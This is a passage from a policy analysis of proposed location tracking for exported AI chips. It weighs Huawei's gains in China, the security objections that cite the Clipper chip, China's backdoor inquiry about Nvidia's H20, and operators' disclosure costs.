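European companies could already build satellites about as good as American ones. Buyers of AI chips have fewer alternatives, since China can't yet make enough advanced chips for its own market. An "ITAR-free" chip would also be harder to make, because under the foreign direct product rule, removing American parts would not be enough to avoid US export controls.

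Chips are also the more worrying case because a company that builds its software around one kind of chip may stay with that supplier for years, whereas a satellite operator can buy its next satellite from someone else. Tiahrt argues that customers who invest in a competing system will be hard to win back. The difficulty of switching would also keep many of Nvidia's present customers from leaving over a location check, though new buyers have less to lose by choosing another system.

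Tiahrt's best point is that a mistake written into law can take years to fix. Congress had put the satellite rules in statute, so the president could not change them, and reform took nearly 15 years. Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act would reduce that risk by letting the Commerce Department waive the requirements.

### Huawei's growth in China

Critics also point to Huawei's sales as evidence that American controls help Chinese competitors. *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, by Baptista and Pan, gives figures from the research company IDC for the first half of 2026. The table's 2025 figures for Nvidia and for all suppliers are calculated from the growth rates reported there.

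| AI chips shipped in China | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 1.21 million | 678,000 |
| Huawei | Just over 300,000 | 572,000 |
| All other suppliers | About 390,000 | 758,000 |
| Total | About 1.9 million | 2.01 million |

Market growth explains little of Huawei's gain. Total shipments rose by about 5%, so Huawei would have shipped about 17,000 more chips if it had kept its 2025 share of around 16%, but it shipped about 270,000 more. Demand may have grown much faster than shipments, however, since shipments can't exceed supply. The other suppliers together gained even more than Huawei, which suggests customers were replacing Nvidia's chips with whatever they could get.

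The US and Chinese governments both reduced Nvidia's sales. The United States bars Nvidia's best chips from China, and Beijing promotes domestic chips and makes companies seek approval to import the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. Baptista and Pan name both countries' policies as causes but don't estimate how much each contributed.

Chinese policy seems to have been the more immediate cause of the fall in Nvidia's shipments in early 2026. Washington had relaxed its rules by then, and by May BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips for China, far more than the roughly 530,000 by which Nvidia's shipments fell. However, chips approved in May could hardly have arrived by June. In August Nvidia told regulators that it had sold only a small quantity to China because the Chinese government restricts such sales, according to Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia*, which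 draws on an Associated Press report.

American controls may still be the deeper cause. Chinese companies have learned from four years of changing restrictions that Washington can cut off their supply, and Dünya's *Nvidia Çin'de kan kaybediyor* reports that Chinese data-centre operators now put great weight on secure supply when they invest. The Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry before 2022, but the controls gave private companies a reason to want one too.

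IDC counts weak and strong chips equally, and it doesn't specify which Nvidia products make up the 678,000 or whether they include smuggled ones. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's statement in August that its revenue from Chinese data centres was close to zero.

None of this evidence measures the cost of monitoring. Congress had not passed a tracking requirement by June 2026, and Nvidia lost sales in China because of prohibitions and import policy. Better evidence would be a rise in Huawei's sales in places such as Malaysia or the Gulf after Nvidia began to require tracking there. IDC's figures cover only China, and Nvidia announced its requirement on 30 November, too recently to have affected sales.

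### Whether tracking makes chips less secure

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy sets out the security objection most fully. American companies and government agencies use the same chips that Nvidia exports. If attackers found a flaw in the tracking system, they might be able to locate the chips in military or intelligence computers, disrupt them or shut them down. Old chips could keep the flaw for years after engineers had fixed it in new ones.

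The Center cites the Clipper chip as a historical example. The US National Security Agency developed the chip in 1993 to encrypt phone calls while letting the government listen in. The following year, an AT&T researcher found a serious design flaw in the access system, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* uses the same example to argue against building secret or compulsory controls into hardware.

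Clipper is a good argument against giving a government access to what a chip processes, but a location check doesn't need that access. The random number and signed reply in delay-based verification contain none of the customer's data and no command that could stop the chip. Shutting down the chip requires another feature, either a command it obeys or a licence it needs to run. The Center describes a licensing proposal from the think tank RAND, under which each licence would allow a limited amount of processing and the owner would have to keep renewing it.

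The table compares what could go wrong with three designs.

| Design | What the server receives | What an attacker who took over the server could do | Effect of an ordinary fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed location reply | A signature and its delay | Learn roughly where chips are, or falsify their locations | Officials ask an honest owner why a chip is silent |
| Monitoring software such as Fleet Intelligence | Chips' identity, location, condition and use | Learn how many chips a company has and how busy they are | A customer's records have a gap |
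| Licence to run | A request for permission | Refuse permission and stop the chips | An honest customer's chips may stop working |

Nvidia's engineers say their Fleet Intelligence software can only read information from a machine, not change its settings. Customers can inspect the source code and a sample of the data it sends. This is a good answer to the fear of a kill switch in that software, but any program that runs on a server and connects to the internet may have a flaw that lets an attacker in. Outsiders can look for such flaws in the public code, but they can't tell from it how well Nvidia protects the information it collects.

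The Center also warns that tracking would need extra components and power and would slow the chips down. This objection would matter if manufacturers had to redesign their hardware, but it is weak against timed replies from existing chips, because signing a short message once an hour takes almost no computing.

A location check can therefore be fairly safe if the law keeps it separate from any power to disable chips. Huizenga's amendment comes closer to that separation than Cotton's original bill. But Foster's plan for chips that need a licence to run would bring back the risk the Center fears most.

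### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them".

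The regulator based its case largely on what Americans had said. According to Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025), the regulator noted that US lawmakers wanted location tracking in exported chips, apparently a reference to the Chip Security Act. It also claimed that American AI experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology "mature". Even if Nvidia could build such features, that is not evidence that it put them in the H20.

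The regulator treated tracking and shutdown as one danger, as some American critics do. Nvidia denied having hidden controls of either kind, but its denial did not cover location software that customers knowingly install. In August 2025 Nvidia distinguished optional features under the user's control from hardware backdoors, and four months later it announced Fleet Intelligence as an opt-in service. That distinction depended partly on users having a choice, but some foreign cloud companies now have to use the service.

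The dispute shows that a bill can damage trust before it becomes law. It is harder to say how much damage this one did, because Beijing already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips and could have found another reason to discourage the H20. China also objects to much more than tracking. Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks* reports that in November 2026 the foreign ministry described American controls in general as "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction". Dropping location checks would probably not satisfy Beijing, so the reactions of buyers elsewhere matter more.

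### What operators have to disclose

Malaysia and Singapore have so far responded by doing more checking themselves. Malaysia plans a disclosure law, and Singapore has brought fraud charges and opened an investigation into Megaspeed. Both governments prefer to act under their own laws, but their responses don't suggest that they regard all monitoring as an insult.

Private operators have more to lose, because they may have to tell suppliers who their customers are and what those customers are working on. Some must also show Nvidia where their chips are. A cloud company's customer list is valuable, and Nvidia also supplies that company's competitors. Hoefer adds that a chip-tracking system could reveal the locations of sensitive sites.

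BIS could ask for less information without weakening the location check. It needs a chip's serial number and approximate location to find out whether the chip has reached China, but not the names of the customers using it. BIS does need those names to enforce the limits on renting, but operators could give them to an independent auditor instead of Nvidia. A government ministry that runs its own AI servers might still refuse to let a foreign company record where they are. Such buyers may find occasional inspections by an agreed auditor more acceptable than constant location signals.

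Some of the commercial damage since November has come from the restrictions themselves. Moonshot dropped its Indonesian deal because of the limits on supplying Chinese companies, so looser monitoring would not have saved it. Operators may soon give a fuller account of their costs, since the public has 60 days from the rule's publication to comment (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*), which puts the deadline in mid-January 2027.

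### Whether verified buyers get easier access

Supporters of tracking expect it to increase sales. In June 2026 six companies that specialise in tracking international shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act. They predicted "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and access to new markets, according to an NBC News report quoted in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* (2026). All six could gain business from the law, as could GeoComply, which sells location checks and supports the Act in ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026).

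Their prediction could be right despite their interest, but that depends on what Washington does in return. Huizenga (2026) would have the Commerce Department develop incentives for companies to adopt security mechanisms. That falls short of promising faster licences, so a buyer that accepted tracking could still wait six months for its chips.

There are precedents for easing export controls in exchange for monitoring. When the United States took most commercial satellites off the munitions list in 2014, it kept the ban on sending them to China. The two departments had proposed letting 36 partner countries receive many parts without a licence, while keeping launch monitoring where the risk justified it. Similarly, in return for regular reports, BIS already exempts American-owned chip buyers in the five newly restricted countries and pre-approves foreign data-centre operators.

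A small Malaysian cloud company is less likely to benefit, since it isn't American-owned and may lack the staff to win pre-approval. BIS could offer it a licence decision within two weeks if it accepted surprise visits and its chips responded to location checks. On the earlier assumptions, cutting the wait from six months to two weeks would save about $1,570 in interest on each H100, roughly 90 times the yearly cost of an audit. If few companies accepted such an offer, that would be good evidence that they object to the monitoring itself.
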